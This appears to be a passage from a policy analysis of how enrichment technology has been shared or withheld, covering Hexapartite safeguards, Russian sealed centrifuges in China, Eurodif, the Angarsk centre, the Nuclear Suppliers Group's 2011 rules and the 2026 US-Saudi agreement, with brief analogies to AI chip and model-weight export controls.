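In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training transcript from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were refused entry to the Almelo plant. They could work outside, he says, but from there they could give no assurance against diversion or higher enrichment. His dates do not match the other records, but the dispute itself is well documented. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used released American, British and German documents and found that disputes over access to sensitive areas had delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade.

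The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, Euratom and the six states that held centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany). West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States over whether safeguards under the NPT should address undeclared material and activities. The negotiators set this question aside and worked on specific measures.

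According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, which is based on the project's own text, they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas. Unannounced visits are meant to deter an operator from rearranging the cascades to make weapons-grade uranium, because an inspector might arrive before the operator could put them back. Limiting how often inspectors visit reduces what they can learn about the machines.

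The project ended on 4 February 1983. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports its conclusion that combining visits with outside checks met the IAEA's objectives while minimising the risk of revealing sensitive information, and that this approach should apply equally to all technology holders. The gamma-radiation measurements inspectors take in the halls can show whether the gas is above a set enrichment level without showing how the centrifuges enriched it.

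Political compromise largely settled the question of access to the cascades, according to a notice of a talk by Walker at Harvard's Belfer Center. Walker found that the three Urenco governments struggled through the project's first year to form a common position. By late 1981, he found, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would carry out a threat to settle inspection terms for Almelo with the IAEA on their own. He concedes that the partnership arguably slowed inspection at Almelo, but thinks there is a stronger argument that its value against proliferation, together with the access rules, was worth more than a separate Dutch deal would have been. He seems right about the result, but inspectors went for years without an agreed right to enter the cascade halls while the owners negotiated among themselves.

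In 2009 the IAEA was still using the same basic approach, with some improvements, at large centrifuge plants. For a new plant in a state with a full safeguards agreement, the government must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) urges builders to plan for inspection at that stage to avoid costly changes later.

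Inspection is less certain at American and French plants, because the NPT does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept it. The Treaty of Paris commits the United States to put new plants on the list from which the IAEA may choose sites to inspect. The five governments only "consider" that the plants should have inspections equivalent to those in Europe. Some safeguards specialists have asked whether inspectors' time would be better spent in states without nuclear weapons.

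### Russian centrifuges in China

Russia has sold sealed plants to China, a customer with more reason to copy them. Under agreements that began in 1992, it supplied centrifuges for plants at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province, and Lanzhou, in Gansu. The first units started up in the late 1990s and the last in the early 2010s, and together they have a capacity of about 1.5 million SWU a year. Russia made the machines and delivered working plants, but by most accounts it did not transfer the design or license China to make the centrifuges. China let the IAEA inspect the Hanzhong plant. The contracts are not public, so outsiders do not know what they allowed Chinese staff to open, repair or keep when a machine failed.

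China now makes its own centrifuges. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation announced in 2013 that a plant with domestic machines was operating at Lanzhou, and China has since expanded its enrichment capacity mainly with its own machines.

The timing fits China having copied the Russian centrifuges, since its domestic plant came more than a decade after they arrived and Chinese engineers had worked beside them throughout. It also fits independent development, since China had been studying centrifuges for decades before the first Russian delivery. A large state programme with money and a growing market for reactor fuel could plausibly have finished the work without help. Analysts would need to compare the rotors, bearings and materials of the two machines to tell which happened, but neither country publishes such details.

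The Russian plants probably helped China develop its own centrifuges even if nobody opened the sealed machines. Running a plant would have taught Chinese staff how to operate cascades and shown Chinese designers what performance a good machine could reach, and no seal could have prevented that. On the public evidence, black-box terms did not stop a capable customer from building its own centrifuges, but nobody outside the two governments can say whether the seal itself failed. The consequences for weapons were small in this case. China had already tested a bomb made with its own highly enriched uranium in 1964, so Russia mainly risked creating a future competitor.

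## The case for shares without technology: Eurodif and the Angarsk centre

A sealed plant still puts working centrifuges in the customer's country. Two other ventures each kept their machines in one country and sold foreign states a share in the business. Eurodif, which five countries founded in 1973, built an enrichment plant in southern France. Russia set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2007. In both cases the partners got a claim on enriched uranium or profits, while the host kept the plant and the knowledge needed to build another. A rough AI equivalent would be a state that owns part of a data centre abroad and has a right to some of its output, but never receives the models' weights.

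Supporters of this arrangement think it offers a state more than an ordinary fuel contract does. A shareholder has a fixed entitlement, a say in the company and part of the profits, and the host does not have to trust it with any secrets. The value of the shares depends on the rights attached to them, which differ a good deal between Eurodif and the Angarsk centre.

### Eurodif's shares

The French president, Georges Pompidou, proposed a European enrichment plant in late 1969, and in 1972 several governments agreed to study the idea. Britain and the Netherlands took part but left in 1973, and West Germany, their partner in Urenco, did not join Eurodif, the company that came out of the study. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif, but Sweden withdrew in 1974. That year Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, was chosen over Tarquinia in Italy as the site for the plant, which opened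 in 1979.

According to the IAEA expert group of 2005, each Eurodif member's share of the uranium produced matched its share of the investment. The plant had a nominal capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, so a 10% share was about a million SWU, enough to refuel nine or ten large reactors. The members intended to use the uranium in their own power stations.

Members had to take and pay for the share of the product they were entitled to, whether or not they had reactors to use it. Italy had signed up for 23 per cent. When its nuclear programme fell behind, it could not use that much uranium and tried to change its terms with the consortium.

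Iran acquired its stake in Eurodif through a joint company with France. Under an agreement of June 1974, France was to sell Iran nuclear power stations and bring it into the enrichment business. The two countries' state nuclear bodies set up the company, Sofidif, with 60 per cent for France and 40 per cent for Iran. Sofidif acquired a quarter of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 per cent, the share that Sweden had given up. The Shah also lent $1 billion for the plant, and Iran lent another $180 million in 1977.

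This indirect holding suited France, which owned 27.8 per cent of Eurodif directly and, as majority owner of Sofidif, could direct another 25 per cent. France therefore controlled just over half the shares with a financial interest of about 43 per cent, and Iran was a minority partner in a French-controlled company.

### Why the partners had nothing to copy

Eurodif's plant used gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly faster, but each stage enriches the gas so little that reaching reactor grade takes more than a thousand stages. The barrier, a nickel membrane, was the most sensitive part of the technology, and France was the only member that had it.

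A partner that learned to make barriers would still have had most of the work left to do. The expert group estimated that producing 10 million SWU a year by diffusion would take about 3,000 megawatts of electricity, and the French plan included four reactors to power the plant. The centrifuge plant that replaced it needs about 50 megawatts for a similar output. Even a much smaller diffusion plant would have been expensive, and harder to hide than a centrifuge plant.

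French managers and operators ran the plant, so the partners did not learn to operate one either. If the members had chosen Tarquinia, France would have had to send its barriers to Italy and protect them there, which would have made Eurodif more like the later black-box plants.

The IAEA group concluded that Eurodif restricted all proliferation risks, naming diversion, secret parallel programmes, breakout and the spread of technology. The partners had no plant that they could seize or divert material from. A partner that wanted to build a hidden plant would have got no trained operators from Eurodif and no cover for its purchases. The group did not name theft, the fifth risk it assessed, which depends more on how well the host guards the site than on who owns the shares.

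This reasoning is weak because it overlooks the host. France already had nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to break out, and in 2005 the group counted France's enrichment plants among those outside safeguards. If a state without nuclear weapons hosted a plant under the same structure, it would hold the site, the machines and all the skilled staff. Foreign shareholders could protest if it misused the plant, but without engineers on site they might be slow to notice.

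A share in Eurodif also did not stop one partner, Iran, from looking for enrichment technology elsewhere. The group's 2005 list of countries with enrichment plants leaves out Belgium, Italy and Spain but includes Iran, whose centrifuge technology came from the Khan network and not from the plant at Tricastin.

The group also thought Areva's planned switch to centrifuges posed a problem for its partners. The other shareholders could take part in the broad decision, but they had to rely on France's detailed, confidential assessment of the technical risks without seeing it. The group thought partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable, and that Urenco's model was better in this respect.

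It credited Eurodif with giving its European partners "irrevocable security of supply". That claim does not cover Iran, which fell into a long dispute with France over the loan and the uranium after the 1979 revolution. Eurodif's old plant closed in 2012.

### From an offer to Iran to a company at Angarsk

The expert group had expected that any government opening an existing national plant to foreign owners would probably follow Eurodif's model. Russia did so within two years, although its immediate motive was the crisis over Iran's enrichment programme.

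In November 2005 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, travelled to Iran to propose a jointly owned enrichment venture in Russia. Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, written in late 2008, describes the offer as hastily put together. Iran would have sent uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product, to Russian plants, which would have converted and enriched it for Iranian power stations. Iran dismissed the proposal. A few days before a meeting with Russian officials in January 2006, it announced it would resume its own enrichment work.

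On 25 January President Vladimir Putin presented a wider version to a summit of former Soviet states, proposing that Russia create a network of international fuel-cycle service centres, open to all on equal terms and starting with enrichment. Most outside observers saw this as a repeat of the offer to Iran, and Putin confirmed a week later that Iran was welcome to join. Russia's nuclear industry also had commercial reasons to support the plan. The government was aiming for a quarter of the world market in nuclear fuel services, and one industry official told a reporter that such a venture could "reinvigorate" the industry.

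Russia and Kazakhstan signed the Angarsk centre's founding agreement on 10 May 2007. Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) includes the text of the agreement and the fullest account of what followed, by Anton Khlopkov, director of a Moscow research centre on energy and security.

The Angarsk centre is a small company that owns no centrifuges. It buys enrichment from the Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Complex, an existing Russian plant that could produce about 2.6 million SWU a year in 2011. The plant reserved 600,000 SWU a year for the centre, enough to refuel five or six large reactors. Russia added no capacity. It also kept the centre out of the open market, so members may not resell what they buy.

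### The rule that Russia dropped

Under the Putin government's original plan for the centre, members would give up enrichment at home. Loukianova (2008), in *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, summarised the concept as equal membership for countries that did not plan to develop sensitive technologies of their own. The advantages of joining were supposed to outweigh the disadvantages of forgoing those technologies.

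The draft Angarsk agreement limited membership to organisations from countries without enrichment plants. Khlopkov recounts in Yudin's volume that many states, including Kazakhstan and Ukraine, made clear at the IAEA that they would not give up the right to enrich. The negotiators removed the condition shortly before the signing. Under Article 3 of the final text, the centre serves "primarily" members from states that do not develop enrichment on their territory. This gives those states priority but does not bar them from developing enrichment later.

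Sources disagree about whether participants had to forgo domestic enrichment. Loukianova wrote in 2008 that the company's charter, a separate document from the agreement, required this, and that those that had joined or promised to join had done so. Khlopkov, who describes both documents, found no restriction on national programmes, and the IAEA's summary, *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, supports his account. His account is more likely because it explains why the wording changed and matches the text that the two governments signed. Members may still have made political promises to forgo enrichment, but they could change their minds without breaking the agreement.

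The ban on sharing technology remains unchanged and is much stricter than the handling rules in the Treaty of Washington. Under Article 9, Russia may not give the centre, its members or their citizens any enrichment technology, equipment, materials or engineering solutions, in whole or in part. Foreign representatives may enter the Angarsk complex on the centre's business, but only as Russian law allows.

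### Votes, inspections and the IAEA

A state joins the Angarsk centre through an agreement between governments and then names a company to hold its shares. The state must be a party to the NPT in good standing, a condition that seems to have ended an earlier Russian offer to India. All existing members must approve a newcomer, so even a member with 10 per cent of the shares can block one.

Members have little power beyond that veto. They vote as shareholders, and Russia planned to keep at least half the shares plus one. A joint commission of officials handles disputes and must act unanimously, but it can only make recommendations. The governments negotiate anything it can't settle, and the agreement doesn't provide for arbitration. Urenco's Joint Committee, by contrast, makes decisions that bind the companies.

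The IAEA has no regular part in running the company, although Putin had spoken of centres "under IAEA control". An IAEA representative can advise the joint commission, and by February 2011 had attended one meeting, about the admission of Armenia and Ukraine.

International inspectors also do not regularly check the plant that enriches uranium for members of the Angarsk centre. Russia put the whole Angarsk complex on the list of sites that the IAEA may inspect, but in 2010 the agency chose only the centre's store, which holds a separate reserve of fuel for IAEA members. According to Khlopkov, officials on both sides thought inspecting the enrichment plant was not worthwhile. Russia is a nuclear-weapon state and had no obligation to accept inspection, the agency preferred to spend its money in states without nuclear weapons, and inspectors already knew Russian centrifuges from the plants in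 China.

Khlopkov nonetheless counted greater openness among the results. Angarsk was the first Russian enrichment plant to go on the IAEA's list, and another followed in 2010. He also suggested it as a model for bringing former military plants under international control, since it had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the 1980s. But Loukianova reports that the plant was never linked to the Soviet weapons programme. If she is right, the centre is poor evidence about converting military plants.

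### The shareholders and what they received

Each foreign member was to hold 10 per cent, which entitled it to dividends and to 60,000 SWU a year at market prices. That amount would cover a little over half of one large reactor's yearly refuelling. The table shows how far each state had got by early 2011.

| State | Holding | Entry | Use for the entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 90 per cent, then 80 per cent from October 2010 | Founder, 2007 | None; other Russian suppliers met its needs |
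| Kazakhstan | 10 per cent | Founder, 2007 | No power reactors |
| Ukraine | 10 per cent | Notes exchanged November 2009; shares registered 5 October 2010 | 15 reactors |
| Armenia | 10 per cent, transfer due by mid-2011 | Government agreement August 2009 | One nuclear power station |

Ukraine paid 2.6 million roubles for its shares, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Kazakhstan had paid the same amount, then about $100,000. Ukraine's state-owned holding company, Nuclear Fuel, told the Kyiv Post (2010) that it would soon agree on a procedure for buying enrichment through the centre.

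The centre had little business in its first years. By February 2011 it had carried out one contract, a trial delivery in December 2008 to a customer it did not name, and neither Ukraine nor Armenia held shares at the time. Khlopkov considered Ukraine the only likely source of regular orders, but 60,000 SWU was small compared with the needs of its 15 reactors, which already depended on Russian fuel.

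The benefits that came with membership may have mattered more. Loukianova lists what Russia offered Armenia, including a joint company to explore for and mine uranium, help with safety at the country's ageing Metsamor nuclear power station, and readiness to build a new one. She notes that Russia had to negotiate such packages country by country, which took a long time. The packages also make it hard to judge how attractive the shares were by themselves.

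### The shares since 2014

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 did not immediately end Ukraine's membership of the Angarsk centre. Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015), a newsletter article from Russia's state nuclear corporation, still named Ukraine as a member in June 2015. The only other members it named were Kazakhstan and Armenia, although Russia had talked to more than a dozen countries, including Jordan, Mongolia, South Korea and Viet Nam.

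After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre. They were decreed on 5 February 2023 and run until 2073, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*, an entry in a Ukrainian database of sanctions. It is unclear whether Ukraine still owns its 10 per cent holding, but the sanctions have made the shares useless to it as a source of fuel.

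Reports sometimes confuse the Angarsk centre with the Uranium Enrichment Center, a second company that Russia and Kazakhstan set up in 2006 as an ordinary business. That company first planned to expand capacity at Angarsk, but dropped the plan in 2010 and relied on a larger plant in the Urals. In 2020 Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state uranium company, sold all but one share of its half to a Rosatom subsidiary. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) noted that both countries were still active in the international centre. Kazakhstan's role in the centre since 2022 is not clear.

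The price of the sale helps to show what the Angarsk shares are worth. Kazatomprom received 6.25 billion roubles, about $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom to sell stake in enrichment JV*. Its 10 per cent of the international centre had cost less than a two-thousandth of that. The second company owned just over a quarter of the Urals plant, so Kazatomprom's half gave it an interest in working machines, whereas the international centre had no machines for its shareholders to own. Kazatomprom sold its half because of its own strategy and the state of the enrichment market.

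The founding agreement runs for ten years at a time and renews automatically unless a government gives a year's notice. If it renewed in 2017, the current period ends in August 2027, and a government that wanted to end it at that point had to give notice by August 2026.

### Did any state give up an enrichment programme?

No state is known to have abandoned a planned enrichment programme because it joined the Angarsk centre. The closest case is Ukraine, which was interested in enriching uranium itself in 2007 and then bought into the centre. But it had refused at the IAEA to give up its right to enrich, and there is no sign that it had begun to build anything. Cost alone could explain why it did not pursue enrichment further.

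Loukianova writes that Kazakhstan, despite early doubts, committed to forgo enrichment. If so, it did this while keeping its legal right to enrich and acquiring an interest in a Russian plant through the second company. That interest may have given it a better reason to abstain than its share of the centre did. Armenia, a small country with one nuclear power station, would have had no economic reason to build its own enrichment plant.

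Iran and Uzbekistan, which might have tested the centre, stayed out. Russia had devised the original offer for Iran, which kept enriching uranium. Uzbekistan, a uranium producer, considered an invitation in 2007 and declined. A government source told the Interfax news agency that the country had "its own vision of the matter".

Khlopkov observed that most of the newcomers had neither the technology nor the economic need for their own plants, so the states that found the offer acceptable were mostly unlikely to enrich anyway. Once Russia dropped the condition on national programmes, membership also stopped being evidence that a state had decided not to enrich. The centre may still have dissuaded some states, but this would be hard to see, because a state that feels sure of its fuel never starts a programme.

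### What the host gains and what members risk

Hosting cost Russia very little. Khlopkov put capital spending on the centre and the fuel reserve at about $1 million in total by the end of 2010, excluding the uranium. In return, Russia got diplomatic credit for strengthening non-proliferation, a reason to talk to potential reactor customers, and a majority of the votes, without revealing any technology. Loukianova asked whether Moscow's wish to profit weakened its commitment to non-proliferation. The two aims were compatible as long as customers trusted Russia, since a state that buys Russian enrichment has less reason to build its own plant.

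France gained more because its partners in Eurodif helped pay for a very expensive plant and had to buy its output. This arrangement also gave the partners some influence. Italy could not abandon its obligations without affecting France's finances, and when partners could not take their shares, France had to find money or other customers. As its partners' demand fell, France ended up with a much larger share of the consortium than it had planned.

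A member's position is weak in both ventures once relations with the host go wrong. It has a contract, but the uranium is in the host's plant and can leave only with the host's export licence. The member can't run the machines, and being a shareholder would not teach it how to build others. Urenco's partners each have a plant at home. The expert group warned that joint ownership of existing plants would reassure customers only if there were several such plants in politically diverse countries. Russia opened one, at Angarsk, and Ukraine, which Russia later invaded, was the largest customer among its foreign members.

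Khlopkov thought the centre's most serious shortcoming was that it had no enrichment capacity of its own, which made it less attractive to members. Russia planned to let the centre buy up to 25 per cent of the Angarsk complex. That would have given members a share in a real asset, but the machines would have stayed in Russia, under Russian law and run by Russian operators. Members would still have had little bargaining power, because one that left would have taken back the price of its shares, about $100,000, and Russia would have kept the same plant.

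## The case for refusing transfers: the suppliers' rules of 2011

Shared plants need treaties, companies and willing partners. A government that holds enrichment technology can also decline to export it, and since the 1970s the main exporters have coordinated their refusals through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 2011 the group's members rewrote the two paragraphs on enrichment and reprocessing in its rules for all nuclear exports. These paragraphs are the closest thing governments have to an agreed policy on who may receive the technology.

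### An informal group with written rules

Supplier governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) after India's nuclear test of 1974, when they concluded that the NPT alone would not keep their exports out of weapons programmes. They published their guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. The group now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. It has no founding treaty, and members decide by consensus, usually at a yearly meeting. Paragraph 18 of the NSG's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) requires unanimous consent for any change, so one government can block a stricter rule, as it can on Urenco's Joint Committee.

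Part 1 of the guidelines covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret programme, members added Part 2, on industrial goods that a weapons programme could also use. A member that refuses a Part 2 export notifies the others, so that the buyer can't simply try the next country.

The guidelines bind member governments politically but not legally. Each member writes them into its own export law, which binds its companies. Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, notes that members face no formal consequences for breaking them. In her account, Russia justified sending fuel to India's Tarapur power station by citing an exception for safety emergencies. Other members thought this misused the exception but could do nothing about it. A few months after the 2011 revision, the French foreign minister,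 Alain Juppé, said that the new rules would not stop France from exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology to India, although India does not meet their conditions.

### From a ban to a list of conditions

Before 2011 the guidelines asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" with sensitive technology, to encourage multinational involvement in any plant they sold, and to get the buyer's promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.

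The United States first suggested a stricter rule in 2001, in response to the Tarapur sale, and pressed for it after the Khan network was exposed. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that NSG members refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. The rule would have been easy to apply, since officials would not have had to judge a buyer's intentions. But it would have permanently divided states into those with the technology and those without. Virtually every other member objected, according to Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*.

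France suggested a list of criteria instead, and a Canadian draft became the basis for several years of talks. Under the draft, a sale should not worsen the security situation, and the buyer should have an acceptable reason for wanting the technology and work closely with the supplier to build and maintain the plant. The United States thought this too lax. It accepted the approach in 2008 but asked that suppliers export only complete black-box plants and help run them.

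Later that year the group produced a "clean text", so called because it contained no disputed passages in brackets. Some of its criteria were mandatory. Suppliers could also weigh others that called for judgement, such as the stability of the region, whether the buyer had earlier promised to forgo enrichment, and whether it had a coherent reason to want it. Several members objected:

- **Brazil and Argentina** had no Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. They argued that their joint inspection agency, ABACC, was enough. Hibbs traces Brazil's position mainly to its defence ministry, and Argentina's to consideration for Brazil.
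- **South Africa** held that states sign the Additional Protocol voluntarily, so suppliers should not make it a condition.
- **Turkey** feared that suppliers would refuse it because of its neighbours, however good its own record. It also opposed the black-box requirement.
- **South Korea** had agreed with North Korea in 1992 not to introduce enrichment or reprocessing. It planned to become a major nuclear exporter and did not want the earlier promise to count against it.
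- **Canada** wanted partners to be able to share enrichment technology while they were still developing it.

All of these states were members of the group and were defending options they might want later. The negotiators dropped or softened the disputed criteria, and South Africa, the last holdout, consented at the Noordwijk meeting in June 2011.

### The revised text

The new paragraphs are in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). Paragraph 6 keeps the old policy of restraint and applies it especially to any state with companies or other bodies that more than one NSG member has recently refused a Part 2 export. It then lists six criteria. Suppliers should not authorise a transfer unless the recipient meets all of them:

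1. It belongs to the NPT and complies fully with it.
2. The IAEA's secretariat has not reported it to the agency's board for a serious breach of safeguards in a case still open, the board is not asking it for further steps to build confidence, and the agency is able to carry out its inspections there. A later decision by the board or the UN Security Council that there are adequate assurances lifts this bar.
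3. It follows the NSG's guidelines and has reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
4. It has an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, keeps safeguards in place permanently and controls any transfer to others.
5. It has promised to protect the plant and material to an agreed standard.
6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and keeps to the international safety conventions.

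India fails several of these conditions. It is not a party to the NPT, and it lacks the safeguards on all its nuclear activities that a later clause requires. The Hindu (2011) complained that the rules "effectively nullify" the waiver that the NSG had granted India in 2008. Hibbs disagrees, because the waiver itself made sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7, and India knew that members intended to tighten those paragraphs.

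Clause 6(b) lets suppliers take account of "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. This wording replaced criteria that Turkey had opposed, but Hibbs thought the change made no difference in substance, since a supplier can still refuse a state because of its region or because it has no convincing need. Suppliers should refuse any state that fails one of the remaining criteria, but meeting them all does not guarantee that any government will sell.

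The compromise on inspections is in 6(c). Suppliers should authorise transfers only when the recipient has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", is carrying out other suitable agreements with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. The regional arrangement refers to ABACC, which announced that the NSG had recognised its arrangement as an alternative to the protocol. Viski, however, reads "pending this" to mean that Brazil and Argentina should eventually adopt the protocol. Hibbs writes that members knew the wording was vague and accepted it to get agreement on the rest.

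Under 6(d) a supplier should consult the other members on its terms before a transfer begins. Under 6(e), if a transfer goes ahead, the supplier should encourage the recipient to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation "as an alternative to national plants". This is the only place where the rules favour joint ownership. A state that wants a purely national plant remains eligible for a transfer, and it would gain nothing extra under the guidelines by choosing a shared one.

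Paragraph 7 deals with the form in which enrichment technology should travel:

- **Level of enrichment.** The recipient should undertake by law not to enrich above 20 per cent, and suppliers should design the plant to prevent this as far as practicable.
- **No copying.** For any technology that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, which includes the gas centrifuge, suppliers should avoid passing on the knowledge needed to design and make the machines. Recipients should accept the plant under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication". Suppliers may share what regulators and safe operation require.
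- **New methods.** Partners may develop newer technologies together, but the ban on copying applies before they put a prototype into operation. This met Canada's objection.
- **Existing partnerships.** Members of a joint enterprise may go on sharing technology among themselves under their own procedures, so the rules leave Urenco's and ETC's arrangements alone.
- **Inspection and security.** The supplier and recipient should consult the IAEA before construction starts, and the recipient's security should at least match the supplier's.

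Paragraph 7 also makes every state that meets the criteria eligible, and suppliers may not use these arrangements to override a state's rights. Members were trying to respect Article IV of the NPT while limiting what a state can learn from its purchase. The 2023 guidelines repeat both paragraphs almost word for word, although the group had planned to review the arrangements every five years from 2013.

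### The American pledge and Saudi Arabia

A state that the NSG refuses is still free to build its own centrifuges. The United States has sometimes asked countries to give up that option too. Under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, it must conclude an agreement with a country before exporting nuclear technology or fuel to it. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates made a legally binding pledge never to enrich or reprocess on its territory, whether in imported plants or in ones it built itself. Americans call this pledge the "gold standard".

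The American demand that a state give up enrichment and reprocessing works only where the state wants American cooperation more than it wants to keep that option. Viski writes that Washington soon stopped insisting on this because it would have lost other agreements.

Saudi Arabia refused the pledge through more than a decade of talks, and the agreement the two countries signed in July 2026 does not contain it. The agreement runs for 30 years and starts with a two-year joint study of enrichment in the kingdom, which will consider proliferation as well as economics. War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) calls the terms stricter than earlier press reports had suggested. No Saudi plant may enrich above 5 per cent unless the United States agrees after a separate study, and no American may pass on classified information about how enrichment works.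 In practice, that would require a black box. Ynetnews' *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons* summarises press reports with a similar account, in which people familiar with the agreement said that American companies would control any enrichment and keep the technology to themselves.

Critics object most to the inspection terms. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group, points out that Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt an Additional Protocol. Instead, it accepts a bilateral safeguards agreement under which the IAEA would make short-notice visits, but only to sites where the two countries work together. The association thinks the deal conflicts with the NSG's guidelines. Washington might answer that clause 6(c) allows other agreements approved by the IAEA's board, and the board must approve this one. But the clause allows them while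 a state is moving towards a protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not committed to doing so.

*War on the Rocks* calls the limit on inspections "disconcerting" but notes that the IAEA can already demand a special inspection anywhere in Saudi Arabia. However, when the agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The bilateral agreement seems adequate for monitoring a declared plant but much weaker for finding a hidden one, which is the purpose of the Additional Protocol.

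In early December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it, and President Trump could veto such a vote, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel, though the text does not require this. The Democrats won both houses in November, and AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expects in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that the new Congress could make the agreement hard to carry out.

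If the study leads to a plant, the United States will have helped a state without enrichment to acquire it. In 2004, Bush wanted every supplier to refuse such help. The plant would also be the first real test of a black-box plant in a country with no enrichment industry of its own.

### What refusal achieves

The main argument for refusal is that it demands little of the supplier, which needs only the export-licensing office it already has. It does not have to finance a plant, share control of a company, guarantee anyone's fuel or trust foreign staff. Refusal also keeps down the number of enrichment plants, which are expensive to inspect. The guidelines also provide for the buyer, since paragraph 12 asks suppliers to help other states obtain nuclear material and use the commercial fuel market.

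Viski found no case since the NSG's formation of a state gaining its first enrichment or reprocessing capability by openly importing it from a supplier. Hibbs allows for a very few exceptions to suppliers' general refusal to transfer the technology, most of them sales to states that already had it. The 2011 rules deserve little credit for this good record, because suppliers had already been refusing for more than 30 years under a guideline that called only for restraint. Suppliers also had commercial reasons not to create competitors.

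Refusing transfers has limits. Viski concludes from the cases of India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan that states turned to other routes. They bought industrial goods with civilian uses, gave false information about the end user, recruited scientists, used their intelligence services or got secret help from other governments. The Khan network sold designs that Pakistan had stolen and no supplier had licensed. Export rules also can't stop a state that develops its own machines.

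Viski answers that controls make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and that governments should combine them with other measures. Her main example is weak. She suggests that limits on enrichment and reprocessing exports would have hindered North Korea, but North Korea began with a Soviet research reactor, which is neither kind of plant, so the 2011 paragraphs would not have covered it. The general argument is still sound, because a state that has to smuggle parts one at a time usually needs longer than one that can order a plant, which gives inspectors more chances to notice.

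Refusing transfers also creates political problems. Article IV of the NPT promises the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries see the NSG as a cartel that breaks this promise. Iran has long said that it developed enrichment because suppliers denied it technology and fuel. That is probably not the whole explanation, given the secrecy of its early programme, but Hibbs reports that other non-aligned states at the IAEA sympathise with the complaint. The agency needs these states' votes and cooperation when it tries to strengthen inspections.

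Refusal also works only if every supplier refuses. The Trump administration defends the Saudi agreement partly by arguing that Riyadh would otherwise turn to Russia or China. Both belong to the NSG and accepted the same conditions in 2011, so the argument holds only if they would ignore those conditions.

### Export controls on AI

The United States has applied a similar policy to AI. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of machines for making such chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let close allies buy chips almost freely, limited the quantities most other countries could buy, and required licences to send the weights of the most capable closed models to many destinations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply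 with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, which left no general licensing requirement for weights. The administration has since loosened the chip controls too. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

American policy now favours selling AI to friendly states. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote exports of complete AI systems, in which groups of companies offer chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications as a package, with government help on finance. An exported chip is a little like a sealed centrifuge, since the buyer can run it for years without learning how to make one. But if a package put a model's weights on computers the buyer controlled, the weights would not be sealed off in this way. AI also has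 no equivalent of the NSG, in which dozens of suppliers agree on export conditions, or of Article IV, under which a refused state could claim a right to the technology.

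## The case for national capability: states that decline to depend on others

Brazil, Iran and Pakistan have all built their own enrichment plants. Governments that insist on doing so argue that a state that uses a technology it cannot produce is at the mercy of its suppliers, whatever contracts it has signed. Iran has pressed this argument hardest. Since 2005 it has turned down foreign fuel and a share in a plant abroad, and enrichment was one of the main disputes before the war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

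### What a fuel contract does not provide

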